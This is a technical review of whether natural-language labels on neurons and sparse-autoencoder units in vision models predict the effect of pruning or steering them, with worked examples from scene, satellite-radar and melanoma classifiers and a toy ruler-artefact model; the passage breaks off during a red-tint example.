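# Acting on natural-language feature labels in medical-imaging and driving models

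## What a feature label is and what it predicts

Feature labelling is a way of inspecting a neural network in which a person or a program attaches a short label, such as "ruler" or "close to cyclist", to a quantity inside the network. Engineers take the label to describe what that quantity tracks. Researchers have tried this on models for skin photographs, X-rays and road scenes, where reliance on a wrong cue can hurt someone. For instance, if doctors mostly measured the lesions that worried them, a skin-cancer classifier trained on their photographs might have learned to call a lesion melanoma because a ruler lies next to it. The ruler is then an artefact, something in the image that correlates with the diagnosis but is not evidence for it. An engineer who finds a feature labelled "ruler" in such a model will want to switch it off.

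That plan assumes that the description is right and that the feature affects the diagnosis in the way the description suggests. The second assumption can be false even when the description is perfect.

### Neurons, directions and dictionary units

A vision network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's numbers. The last layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. For example, a higher melanoma logit means a higher predicted probability of melanoma. A feature is any internal quantity that an engineer can read and change.

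The simplest feature is a single neuron, one entry in a layer's list of activations. Neurons need no extra fitting, but many do not correspond one-to-one with concepts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) notes that several neurons can do the same job and that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes.

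To find a concept direction, a person first chooses a concept, such as stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect images that show the concept and a set of random images, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the network. The concept direction, or concept activation vector, is the vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. To test whether a class depends on this direction, they compute how fast the class logit h rises as the activations move along v, which is the dot product ∇h · v. The score is the fraction of the class's images for which this number is positive. Even random images yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit against fresh random images, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose score differs reliably from 0.5.

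Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features without starting from a list of concepts. An SAE is a second network, trained to reconstruct the first network's activations using a few active units from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) applies SAEs to vision models. Its method encodes an activation vector x as f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and reconstructs x as Df + c. Training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c so that the reconstruction stays close to x while few entries of f are active. The dictionary has 24,576 units, 32 times the number of entries in x. Each unit corresponds to one column of D, which is the direction in which the unit pushes the activations when it is active.

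*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines a concept bottleneck model as one that first computes scores for concepts people chose before training, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then computes its prediction from those scores alone. Because people chose the concepts, they know what each score is meant to represent. However, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that when the two stages are trained together and the first passes graded scores to the second, the scores can also encode information about the target beyond whether each concept is present.

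### How a label gets written

Someone has to work out a description for each neuron or SAE unit. Nearly all methods collect the inputs that activate the feature most, propose descriptions, score each one, and keep the best.

A feature's exemplars are the inputs that activate it strongly. MILAN, the labelling system in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, defines them as all inputs on which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. In practice, it takes the 15 images with the highest activation and marks the regions where the neuron fired. A captioning model, trained on about 60,000 human descriptions of such image sets, then proposes candidate descriptions. MILAN scores a candidate d for the exemplars E as log p(d | E) − λ log p(d). The subtracted term penalises phrases that would fit any neuron.

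SemanticLens, the system of Dreyer and colleagues, chooses a neuron's label from a fixed list instead of captioning. It uses a model such as CLIP to embed the neuron's exemplars and the candidate labels in a shared image-and-text space, averages the exemplar embeddings, and picks the closest label. If no label is close enough, it leaves the neuron unlabelled.

More recent systems test the labels they propose. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model uses a scored list of earlier descriptions to propose a new one. An image generator then draws five pictures of the new description, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes its score. After ten rounds, the language model also tries a more general phrase that covers the highest-scoring descriptions. One neuron's early label was "pool table", but the loop found that pictures of weightlifting activated it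 more.

Label faithfulness is how well the finished label predicts when the feature is active. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured it for SAE units by giving a language model a unit's text label and two new images and asking which image activated the unit more. Chance is 50%. Accuracy with the text labels was 59.0% to 62.8% on datasets of bird species and car models, and 71.1% to 74.1% on the more varied ImageNet photographs. The pairs were deliberately hard, with two images that the network represented similarly overall but that differed sharply on the unit in question. Still, the labels left out a good deal of useful information. Accuracy on birds and cars rose to 69.2% to 74.8% when the text was replaced with strongly and weakly activating images, plus pictures of what changed when the unit's activation was raised or lowered.

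If a unit's exemplars all show pale tail feathers on birds in flight, we cannot tell from the pictures alone whether the unit follows the colour, the tail or the flying. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) found that the usual procedure, labelling a unit from its top images, can name an animal when the unit follows the background. They wrote one label for each SAE unit this way. For a second label, they fed the vision encoder a blank white image, added the unit's direction to its activations, and had the attached language model describe the image. They then took the 300 units on which the two labels differed most in how well they matched the active image regions. In 125 of these, the blank-image label named a background, such as a tangle of branches, and the label from the top images named an animal. The count dropped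 to about 20 when the labeller was shown only the active regions, with everything else blacked out. Because they picked these units for their disagreement, the figures don't estimate how often labels are wrong in general, but they do show that a labeller given the right images can still name the wrong thing in them.

### What an engineer can do with a label

Pruning, or ablation, sets the feature's output to zero or to a constant such as its average. Steering raises or lowers the activation while the model runs, without changing the weights. An SAE never reconstructs the activations exactly, so to steer with one, Stevens and colleagues compute the reconstruction error, change the unit, rebuild the activations and add the error back. Any change in the output then comes from the change to the unit and not from the reconstruction error.

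Removing a concept direction edits the whole activation vector x. If v is the concept direction scaled to length one, the edited vector is x − (x · v)v, which has no component along v and is unchanged in all directions at right angles to v. In a concept bottleneck model, a user can overwrite a single concept score and have the model recompute its prediction, for example when the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes the concept's value inside the model and doesn't show what would happen to a patient whose bone spur went away. They also explain that if the final stage could see the image as well as the scores, nobody could change one concept in isolation, because the same information would still reach the prediction directly from the image.

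The slowest option is to use the label to look for problems in the training data. The engineer finds the training images that activate the "ruler" feature, crops or rebalances them, and retrains the model. Retraining produces new features, so the old labels no longer apply, and someone has to check the new model for rulers from scratch.

Any of these edits can fail to change the feature itself. When Gu and colleagues steered SAE units for image patches, the unit changed in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases. Units that describe the whole image, which they steered through combinations of patch units, did so in 87.0% of cases.

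Anyone who acts on a label predicts that the edit will remove the named cue's influence on the output and change little else. Both happened when Stevens and colleagues suppressed a unit for sand in a model that assigns a category to every part of a scene. The model reclassified the sand as "earth, ground" or "water", and its output for the other patches changed little. They present this as a demonstration on selected images, so it shows that the prediction can hold, but not how often it does.

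### What activates a feature and what the feature does

The recipe relies on exemplars, which show only what inputs activate a feature. *What is Missing?* (2026) makes the same point about feature visualisation, which generates the image that most excites a neuron and so models only the path from the input to the neuron. An intervention acts on the path from the feature to the output, and exemplars contain no information about that path.

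Language models provide the most direct evidence that what activates a feature can differ from what the feature does to the output. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose automatic labels had scored among the best. The neurons fired on 64% of the test phrases that fitted their labels (precision 0.64), and half of the phrases on which they fired fitted the labels (recall 0.50). The researchers also changed neuron values to test their effect on the model's answers. For a neuron labelled with years, they could give the model the prompt "The year after Y is", swap in the value the neuron takes for a different year, and see whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels through to the answers. A concept spread over many neurons would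 produce the same null result, so the test is stronger evidence against acting on single neurons than against the labels.

A feature can also have two accurate descriptions, one of the text that activates it and one of its effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, report a feature that activates on text about business competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Trade wars and bidding wars connect the two topics, but a label written from the activating text alone would mention only business. Across several language models, such labels predicted activation better than output-centric labels did, but were generally worse at predicting the effect of steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave every SAE unit one score for how closely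 it follows the input and another for how strongly it promotes its own words in the output. Few units scored high on both. Those in early layers mostly detect input, while those in late layers mostly drive the output. Discarding the units with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

An image classifier chooses among a handful of answers and a language model among a whole vocabulary, so these numbers do not carry over to image classifiers. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report a comparable result for vision in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They forced SAE units in CLIP to high values and measured how much the model's probabilities over a list of concept names shifted. Of 12,000 units in one late layer, 1,322 passed their threshold for being steerable. Some of the rest may still have effects that the test missed, because they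 might act only together with other units or the list might lack the right word for what they do. Still, a unit's label alone gives an engineer no reason to expect that the unit is steerable.

*FADE* (2025), a framework for grading labels, therefore keeps a feature's causal role in the output apart from three measures of how label and activation fit together. (It calls the causal part "faithfulness", which is easy to confuse with label faithfulness in the sense above.)

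### A toy melanoma classifier

Suppose a classifier computes its melanoma logit as 2a + 2b + 3m, where each feature is 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and reports melanoma when the logit exceeds 2.5. Feature a fires on rulers, feature b fires on rulers or large lesions, and feature m fires on the irregular structure that marks melanoma. The labelling program has labelled feature a "ruler" and left feature b unlabelled.

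| Image | Intact | Prune a | Prune b | Prune both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small harmless mole, no ruler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small harmless mole, ruler | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Large melanoma, no ruler | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Large melanoma, ruler | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

In the intact model, a ruler adds 4 to the logit of a small mole, which turns a correct answer into a false alarm. Pruning *a*, as the label suggests, reduces the ruler's contribution to 2. On a large lesion, the same edit reduces it to zero, because the lesion's size has already switched *b* on and the ruler adds nothing more.

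Pruning b helps just as much with the small mole, but a ruler still adds 2 points to a large lesion's score, and a large melanoma photographed without a ruler loses 2 points. Only pruning both removes the ruler's effect in every case, but it also removes all the model's information about size.

The label on a is flawless, because a fires on every ruler and on nothing else. A better description would not improve the result, but the engineer doesn't know that b exists. Such duplicates occur in practice. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), a study of language models, starts from the observation that SAEs split one concept over several units, and finds that choosing units only by how well they correlate with the behaviour is a poor way to steer.

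The toy model also shows that worst-group accuracy can overstate an edit's success. This metric is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, and researchers use it to expose reliance on a misleading cue. Here that subgroup is harmless lesions with a ruler. Pruning a raises worst-group accuracy from 0 to 100%, but half of the ruler's effect on small lesions remains. In a less clear-cut case, such as a small lesion with m at half strength, the score is 1.5 without a ruler and 3.5 with one, so the ruler still decides the diagnosis.

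### Verdicts, wrong labels and controls

Changing the weights on a and b, while keeping the ruler's total effect on a small mole at 4, produces each of the results an engineer can meet after pruning a:

- As predicted: the cue loses its influence and little else changes. With weights 4 and 0, the ruler's effect falls from 4 to 0.
- Partly: the cue keeps some of its influence, or loses it at a clear cost elsewhere. With weights 2 and 2, the effect falls to 2.
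- No effect: with weights 0 and 4, it stays at 4. Feature a detects rulers and the output ignores it.
- Opposite: with weights −2 and 6, it rises to 6, because a had been holding the ruler's influence in check.
- Not tested: nobody made the edit, or nobody measured the cue's influence before and after it.

Every line of this list assumes that feature a is a correctly labelled ruler detector, but a wrong label can lead to the same verdicts. If feature a really fired on ink marks, and the labeller wrote "ruler" because the exemplars also contained rulers, pruning it would also leave the ruler's effect unchanged. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the verdict alone whether the label is wrong or the intervention has failed. To check the label, the engineer has to compare the feature's activation on images that differ only in the ruler. If the activation follows the ruler and the output still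 does not respond to the edit, the label is right and the intervention has failed. A wrong label can be fixed with better exemplars or a better labeller, but after a failed intervention the engineer has to look for the other routes by which the cue reaches the output.

Even a good result needs a comparison, because pruning almost anything changes a network. A matched control applies the same edit to other features, chosen by the same procedure but without the label. Arad and colleagues compared their filter with removing the same number of units at random, which brought no significant gain. Ferrando and colleagues repeated their blank-image labelling with random vectors of the same length and with the directions of other units drawn at random, and the descriptions became much worse. In the toy model, b would be a legitimate control for a. The two edits have identical effects on small moles,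 so a test set of small moles would provide no evidence for the label "ruler", and photographs of large lesions are needed to show that a was the better choice.

How much a verdict matters for patients or road users depends on the kind of system it came from. A benchmark model learns from a public dataset, often one where researchers planted the misleading cue and so know where it is. A clinical research model, such as the melanoma classifier with neurons labelled "ruler" and "red skin", learns from real patients' images, but nobody's treatment depends on it. A test vehicle, such as the self-driving car whose developers read out named concepts, drives on real roads under its developers' supervision. A product is a system that clinics or drivers already use. Success on a planted cue is weak evidence about clinical photographs, because one photograph can contain rulers, ink, hair and plasters,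 and one feature may respond to several of them.

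## Deleting neurons labelled "text" and "fishing"

Researchers first acted on feature labels in models for everyday photographs, and later pruned labelled neurons in a melanoma classifier. All the models in this section are research models, and nobody's treatment or safety depends on them.

### Changing the picture instead of the network

In the oldest of these tests, from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas edited the picture and left the network unchanged. They labelled the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, a common image network, which they used to classify photographs by scene. Their labels are logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". For each neuron, a search program looks for the formula whose image regions best overlap the regions where the neuron fires. Each formula's score is the area of the intersection divided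 by the area of the union, so a perfect match scores 1. Single-concept labels averaged 0.059 and formulas of up to ten terms averaged 0.099, so even the long labels overlapped only loosely with the neurons' activity. The longer formulas were still an improvement over single concepts. For example, one neuron has the single-concept label "bullring" but fires on sports fields in general, except football fields.

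These neurons feed directly into the class scores, so the weight between a neuron and a scene class measures how strongly the neuron pushes towards that scene. Mu and Andreas combined these weights with the neurons' labels. The neuron for non-blue water pushes towards "swimming hole", which suggests that turning the water blue should weaken that answer. When they turned it blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". Another neuron pushes towards "clean room" but also fires on ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* uses the same method with a neuron whose description mentions both animals and vehicles. With a military vehicle pasted into the picture, the model predicted "amphibian".

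These examples are hand-picked, with no overall success rate. The igloo worked at most sizes and positions unless it was very small, but pasting a cradle into a street to produce "fire escape" was less reliable. Editing a picture also changes many features at once, so the labelled neuron need not be the cause. Blue water also produced "grotto" in other networks trained on the same photographs, even though they do not contain that neuron. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of bias in the training data and warn against treating such labels as causal proof. Learning what a neuron contributes requires editing the neuron itself.

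### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN, the 2022 labelling system, made that kind of edit possible with labels in ordinary English. It chooses the description d that has the highest pointwise mutual information with the neuron's exemplars E:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d) = log [p(d | E) / p(d)]

MILAN's captioning model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who sees these exemplars would write d. A small language model trained on the same human descriptions estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any neuron. The ratio measures how much more likely d becomes once we know which neuron we are describing.

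Suppose people would write "objects" for 10% of all neurons, and the probability that they would write it for this neuron is also 10%. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the phrase carries no information about this neuron. If they would write "words and letters" with probability 8% for this neuron but only 0.5% in general, the ratio is 16 and its natural logarithm is about 2.8. A captioning model alone would output "objects", because 10% is more than 8%, but mutual information gives a higher score to "words and letters".

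In practice, the full subtraction also penalises common words such as "the" and produces broken phrases. MILAN therefore multiplies log p(d) by a weight λ of 0.2 and scores only the 50 or so candidates to which its captioning model assigns a high probability. "Words and letters" still scores higher in the example, at −1.47 against −1.84.

The researchers also tested whether the wording of a neuron's description is related to the neuron's importance. They deleted neurons from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, 2% at a time in an order set by some property of the descriptions, and compared the results with five random orders. Accuracy fell faster than in the random runs when they started with neurons whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they started with neurons whose descriptions joined unrelated things,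 such as dog faces and cupcakes. However, the adjective neurons are mostly in early layers and the mixed ones mostly in late layers. The random orders did not control for layer, so the neurons' position could explain some or all of the difference.

### Deleting the "text" neurons

Writing in an image can mislead models trained on images and text together. For example, one model classifies an apple as an iPod because the word "iPod" is written on it. To create a similar weakness, the MILAN researchers took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each, printed the correct class name in the top-left corner of half the images, and trained a new ResNet18 on them. They then tested it on 1,000 images, each printed with a randomly chosen class name that was usually wrong. The misleading words lowered the network's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points, from 69.9% on images without added words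 to 58.8%.

MILAN described 1,024 of the network's neurons, and 300 of the descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers deleted each of these 300 neurons on its own and measured the loss of accuracy on validation images held out from the training set. They then deleted the neurons one after another, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy the least. For comparison, they ranked all the neurons in the same way, ignoring the labels, and deleted them in that order.

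| Neurons deleted | Gain in accuracy on misleading images | Share of the 11.1-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 13 "text" neurons, number chosen with the misleading images | 4.9 points | 44% |
| 8 "text" neurons, number chosen with validation images only | 3.1 points | 28% |
| Neurons ranked without regard to label | under 1 point | under 9% |

The 28% is the better estimate of what an engineer could achieve, because an engineer looking for an unknown cue has no test set with that cue scrambled. The gains are 49 and 31 more correct answers out of 1,000 images. They come from one trained network, so another training run could change them.

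Ranking by validation accuracy alone gained less than a point, so the label accounts for at least 3.9 of the 4.9 points. The ranking does badly alone because half the validation images carry a correct class name, which makes a neuron that helps the network use that name look valuable. The ranking therefore tends to keep the neurons that an engineer would want to delete, and restricting the choice to "text" neurons corrects for this. Nobody tested deleting 13 randomly chosen "text" neurons, so we do not know whether the ranking helped within the labelled group.

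The comparison is also not quite a matched control. Ranking all 1,024 neurons puts the most dispensable ones in the network at the top, and deleting those may change almost nothing. A fairer control would draw 300 neurons at random, rank and delete them in the same way, and repeat this many times. If some of those draws also produced gains of three or four points, less of the improvement could be attributed to the label "text".

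It is harder to tell whether the edit affected anything else. After the eighth deletion, validation accuracy starts to fall and does not recover. The network may be getting worse at recognising objects, or it may be relying less on correct class names in the images, as the researchers intended. Comparing accuracy on images without words before and after the deletions would distinguish these explanations, but *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports only the accuracy before.

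More than half of the gap remained, which could happen even if the labels were correct. The 13 deletions left 287 "text" neurons in place, and unlabelled neurons may also encode the words, like feature b in the toy melanoma classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, 2025) argues that networks like AlexNet, an early image classifier, spread their representations over many neurons. It recommends explaining them through principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. If so, deleting single neurons was likely to leave part of the cue behind.

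### The "fishing" neurons in a satellite model

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced Describe-and-Dissect, a labelling system that needs no training of its own. It adds close-up crops of the active regions to a neuron's exemplars, captions each image with one model, and uses a language model to condense the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then produces ten pictures for each candidate. The system runs these pictures through the network and picks a label based on how strongly they activate the neuron and how closely they resemble the original exemplars. In a crowdsourced comparison of four labelling methods on a ResNet-50, workers chose Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best match for a neuron's top images 51% of the time, and MILAN's 13%.

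Bai and colleagues then used the labels on a ResNet-50 trained to sort satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset into ten kinds of land cover, such as forest, pasture and river. They counted the most common words in the labels of the fourth and last block of layers. "Fishing" came first, with 41.65% of the neurons, which is about 853 of 2,048. Deleting all of them changed nothing:

| Neurons deleted | Average accuracy | Annual crops | River | Highway | Permanent crops | Each of the other six classes |
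|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.26% | 95.00% | 92.80% | 96.00% | 90.80% | 91.50% to 98.67% |
| "Fishing" (41.65%) | 95.26% | 95.00% | 92.80% | 96.00% | 90.80% | unchanged |
| "Pink" or "purple" (29.74%) | 24.33% | 88.33% | 76.00% | 62.00% | 18.80% | 0% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the fishing neurons are irrelevant to the task. That is true in a sense, but it is suspicious that deleting all 853 left the number of correct answers unchanged in every one of the ten classes. The reported percentages fit a test set of 2,700 images, of which the intact network classified 2,572 correctly. If the neurons had been sending even weak signals to the output, removing them should have changed the scores slightly, and at least one borderline image would probably have been classified differently.

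The simplest explanation is that these neurons already output zero on satellite images, so deleting them changes nothing. A pruning command that failed would give the same table row, but the collapse after the "pink" and "purple" deletions makes this less likely. Bai and colleagues report no activation figures for the fishing neurons, so we can only infer that they are inactive. Anyone with the model could check by recording each neuron's highest output on the EuroSAT images.

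Silent neurons could get such a label because the exemplars came from a pool that mixed EuroSAT with ImageNet and Broden, two collections of ordinary pictures. A neuron that never responds to satellite images can still respond to a photograph of a man with a fishing rod. Some of the neurons may even be silent on the whole pool. All images then tie for the highest activation, and a program may break the tie by taking the first ones in the file. The first class in ImageNet is the tench, a fish that people mostly photograph in an angler's hands, so "fishing" would reflect only the order of the image files. This is speculation, but it would explain why one odd word appears on two-fifths of the neurons.

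The "pink" and "purple" neurons clearly affect the output, but deleting them does not show that the network relies on these colours as misleading cues for forest, pasture, housing and other classes, which is how Bai and colleagues interpret the collapse. If the fishing neurons are silent, at most 1,195 neurons in the block are active, and the 609 "pink" and "purple" ones make up about half of them. Deleting half of the active neurons at random might be just as destructive. The experiment has no random control, and nobody shifted the colours of the satellite images to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

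Bai and colleagues did run random controls on a different land-cover model, a ResNet-18 trained by a method called Tile2Vec and followed by a separate classifier. They deleted neurons whose labels resembled no other neuron's label, expecting such neurons to contribute little. When they left the classifier unchanged, deleting half of the second layer this way reduced accuracy from 71.6% to 49.5%, while random deletion reduced it to 47.0%. Across the five layers, accuracy was 2.5 to 6.5 points higher after label-based deletion than after random deletion. The labels therefore contained some information about which neurons matter, but many of the neurons chosen as dispensable were not. When the researchers retrained the classifier after each deletion, accuracy stayed between 71.1% and 72.0% because the new classifier could rely on the remaining neurons, so an engineer who measured accuracy only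 after retraining would miss most of the damage.

### Neurons that respond to speckle

An inactive neuron or a carelessly assigned label can make a deletion test uninformative. Singh and Krishna (2026) avoid both problems in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, although they test what neurons respond to and use no text labels. They worked with satellite radar images, which contain speckle, a grain that appears when echoes from many small reflectors interfere with one another. Their main model, SARMAE, learned to reconstruct radar images from a quarter of their patches, using a very large training set.

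Singh and Krishna looked for speckle-selective neurons by showing the model artificial patterns. A neuron qualified only if its response to its preferred pattern exceeded its response to the most similar alternative by a set margin. They found 38 such neurons, 36 of which still qualified with most of the image hidden. They then rearranged the brightness values of speckle to follow the layout of a different pattern. For fine grain, 37 of the 38 neurons responded more to both real speckle and this rearranged version than to patterns with a differently shaped spread of values. "Speckle" is therefore a good description of these neurons, though "a skewed spread of brightness with a long dark tail" is more accurate.

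If these neurons carried the damage that speckle does, repairing them should improve the reconstruction. Singh and Krishna ran each artificial scene through the model twice, once clean and once with speckle, and copied the clean values of chosen neurons into the speckled run. They scored each reconstruction by r, its correlation with the true scene over the hidden pixels, and defined recovery as

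(r restored − r speckled) / (r clean − r speckled), with each difference averaged over scenes.

The 36 selective neurons were compared with six control sets. Restoring the selective neurons did not improve the reconstruction. Recovery was −2.5% (95% interval −4.9% to −0.1%), on a scale where 100% is full repair.

Restoring other neurons repaired a good part of the damage. To estimate how much restoring each neuron in the first encoder layer they examined would help, Singh and Krishna multiplied the difference between its clean and speckled activation by the rate at which r changes with that activation. Restoring the 64 neurons with the highest scores, none of which were among the 36 selective ones, recovered 44.1% on new scenes. In a separate comparison on the same layer, three random sets of 64 recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%. When the researchers restored the 64 highest-scoring neurons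 but held the selective ones at their speckled values, 96.5% of the gain remained.

The 64 neurons appear to carry information about the scene. Copying in clean values from the wrong scene, with the size of the edit held equal, made the reconstruction worse (−20.2% recovery). A neuron that registers noise may not contain any of the picture hidden by the noise, in which case restoring its clean value recovers nothing. In the "text" experiment, by contrast, the word itself misled the network, so removing its signal was enough to help.

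Choosing neurons by their effect has limits too, because the effect depends on the task. The same 64 neurons brought no clear gain when Singh and Krishna used the model to classify land cover. The method is also not ready to clean up radar images. The 64 neurons' clean values are unknown in practice, and when the researchers trained a program to estimate them, recovery was 20.6%, compared with 47.6% for a simple blurring filter on the input. The researchers also altered the inputs in their reconstruction tests on real satellite images, adding speckle to smoothed Sentinel-1 images and filtering the original Capella radar data.

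### Verdicts

Unchanged accuracy counts here as "not tested", and not as "no effect", if the test images never contained the cue.

| Experiment | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blue water and pasted igloos | Not tested | The answers changed as the labels suggested, but nobody edited the neurons. |
| Deleting "text" neurons | Partly | The edit closed 28% to 44% of the gap, and the label did most of the work. |
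| Deleting "fishing" neurons | Not tested | Nobody measured the influence of fishing scenes, and the neurons were probably silent. |
| Deleting "pink" and "purple" neurons | Not tested | Accuracy collapsed, but nobody varied the colours or deleted a random set of the same size. |
| Restoring speckle-selective neurons | No effect | The damage stayed about the same, or grew very slightly, although the neurons do respond to speckle. |

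## Pruning "ruler" and "red skin" neurons from a melanoma classifier

In the "text" experiment, the researchers planted the misleading cue themselves. Dreyer and colleagues, who built the labelling system SemanticLens, looked for unplanted cues in a classifier for close-up photographs of skin lesions. The classifier is a clinical research model, not a product, and uses VGG-16, an older image network built as a plain stack of layers. It was trained on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs, to separate melanoma from everything else. The "other" class includes harmless moles and two other skin cancers, basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma.

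### From exemplars to an audit score

SemanticLens ran the 2,533 test images through the classifier and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. It cropped each image to the region that drove the neuron. It embedded the crops and phrases such as "ruler visible" with WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on skin images, and scored each neuron against each phrase by the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

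alignment = cos(neuron, phrase) − cos(neuron, empty phrase)

The empty phrase is a sentence template with no concept filled in. If a neuron has a similarity of 0.30 to "ruler visible" and 0.22 to the empty phrase, its alignment is 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08. The subtraction removes the similarity the neuron would have to almost any caption.

Dreyer and colleagues wrote the phrases in advance. The valid phrases describe either the signs dermatologists look for in melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and change over time) or different skin conditions. About two dozen others describe artefacts, including ink, hair, plasters, rulers and reddened skin. Each neuron gets two audit scores, its highest alignment with any valid phrase and its highest alignment with any artefact phrase. A positive artefact score is a warning, and a person needs to look at the exemplars of any neuron that matches neither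 list.

Neurons that match none of the phrases used to label a network can still matter. When Dreyer and colleagues audited an ImageNet classifier's "ox" class, they found such neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. People still have to write the phrases and inspect whatever the phrases miss. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the Berlin institute where the team works, announced SemanticLens as a method that functions "without human intervention", which is a fair description of the labelling step only.

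Alignment describes only what activates a neuron. To estimate how much the neuron contributes to a diagnosis, the researchers used relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output, dividing each score among the neurons that produced it. If three neurons contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a logit of 6, their relevance is 50%, 33% and 17%. This method estimates a neuron's influence without testing it by editing the network. The audit also used each neuron's highest relevance on the test set, so a single unusual photograph can give a neuron a high score.

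Still, an audit needs to measure whether the network uses an artefact, because a network can encode one without using it in its output. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed this in *ICON decomposition* with the same kind of network and the same skin images. They pasted a microscope lens into some melanoma images and measured how much of each layer's variation the lens explained. A VGG-16 trained without the lens still encoded it in its early layers, but filtered it out from the fourth layer before the output onwards. In a model trained with the lens on 40% of melanoma images, the lens explained a large share of the variation all the way to the output.

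### What the audit found

Several neurons had clinically meaningful labels, such as "blue-white veil" and "irregular streaks" for melanoma and "regular border" for benign lesions. Neuron 403 instead responded to measurement scale bars, neuron 508 to blue plasters, and neuron 272 to red skin. All three concepts had high relevance. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", while scale bars counted slightly more towards melanoma.

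The training data probably explain why the classifier responds to plasters. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) describes coloured patches in some benign ISIC images, and the test set of Dreyer and colleagues contained no melanoma with a plaster. A network trained on such images can learn to associate plasters with benign lesions. If a plaster is next to a melanoma, the likely error is a missed cancer, whereas a ruler would more often cause a false alarm.

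### Pruning and retraining

The researchers tried two repairs, pruning and retraining. To prune the network, they removed the 40 of 512 neurons in the penultimate layer that were labelled with these artefacts and changed nothing else. To retrain it, they used the labelled neurons' exemplars to find images with artefacts and removed those images from the data. They then trained the network again while pasting hand-made artefacts onto randomly chosen images, so that a plaster or ruler no longer indicated the diagnosis.

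| Test | After pruning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, without artefacts | Accuracy slightly higher | Accuracy slightly higher |
| Artefacts added to clean images | Only slightly less sensitive | Much less sensitive |
| Red tint, non-melanoma images | Accuracy still fell by over 20% | Much less sensitive |
| Real photographs with red skin or plasters | Smaller logits | Smaller logits |

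Pruning and data cleaning produced very different results in this experiment, although Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens* project page lists them side by side as ways to reduce a model's reliance on unwanted features.

The improvement on clean images was largest for melanoma, where accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. Melanomas make up about 18% of ISIC 2019, so a test set of this size would contain roughly 450, and fewer after the images with artefacts are removed. A gain of 1.4 points therefore means about six more melanomas classified correctly, a difference small enough that chance could produce it. The researchers had also drawn the neurons' exemplars from the test set, so the choice of neurons was not fully independent of the images used to evaluate it.

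Even a larger gain would reveal little about the artefacts, because the clean images contain none. Deleting the 40 neurons did not visibly reduce accuracy, which suggests that they carried little information about the lesions beyond what the other neurons carried.

The experiment compares the original, pruned and retrained networks, but it has no control in which 40 randomly chosen neurons are removed. Without one, we cannot tell whether the slight drop in sensitivity came from choosing neurons by their labels.

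### What the red tint changed

No image generator for skin lesions was available, so the researchers altered real test photographs. To imitate red skin, they blended every pixel with a uniform pink, the average colour of test images with red skin:

new value = 0.7 × old value + 0.3 × pink, where pink is (231, 128, 151) in red, green and blue.

Each colour value moves 30% of the way towards pink, so pixels that are already close to pink barely change. Take two invented but plausible colours:

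| Pixel | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | (200, 150, 130) | (209, 143, 136) | +9, −7, +6 |
| Dark brown mole | (80, 50, 40) | (125, 73, 73) | +45, +23, +33 |

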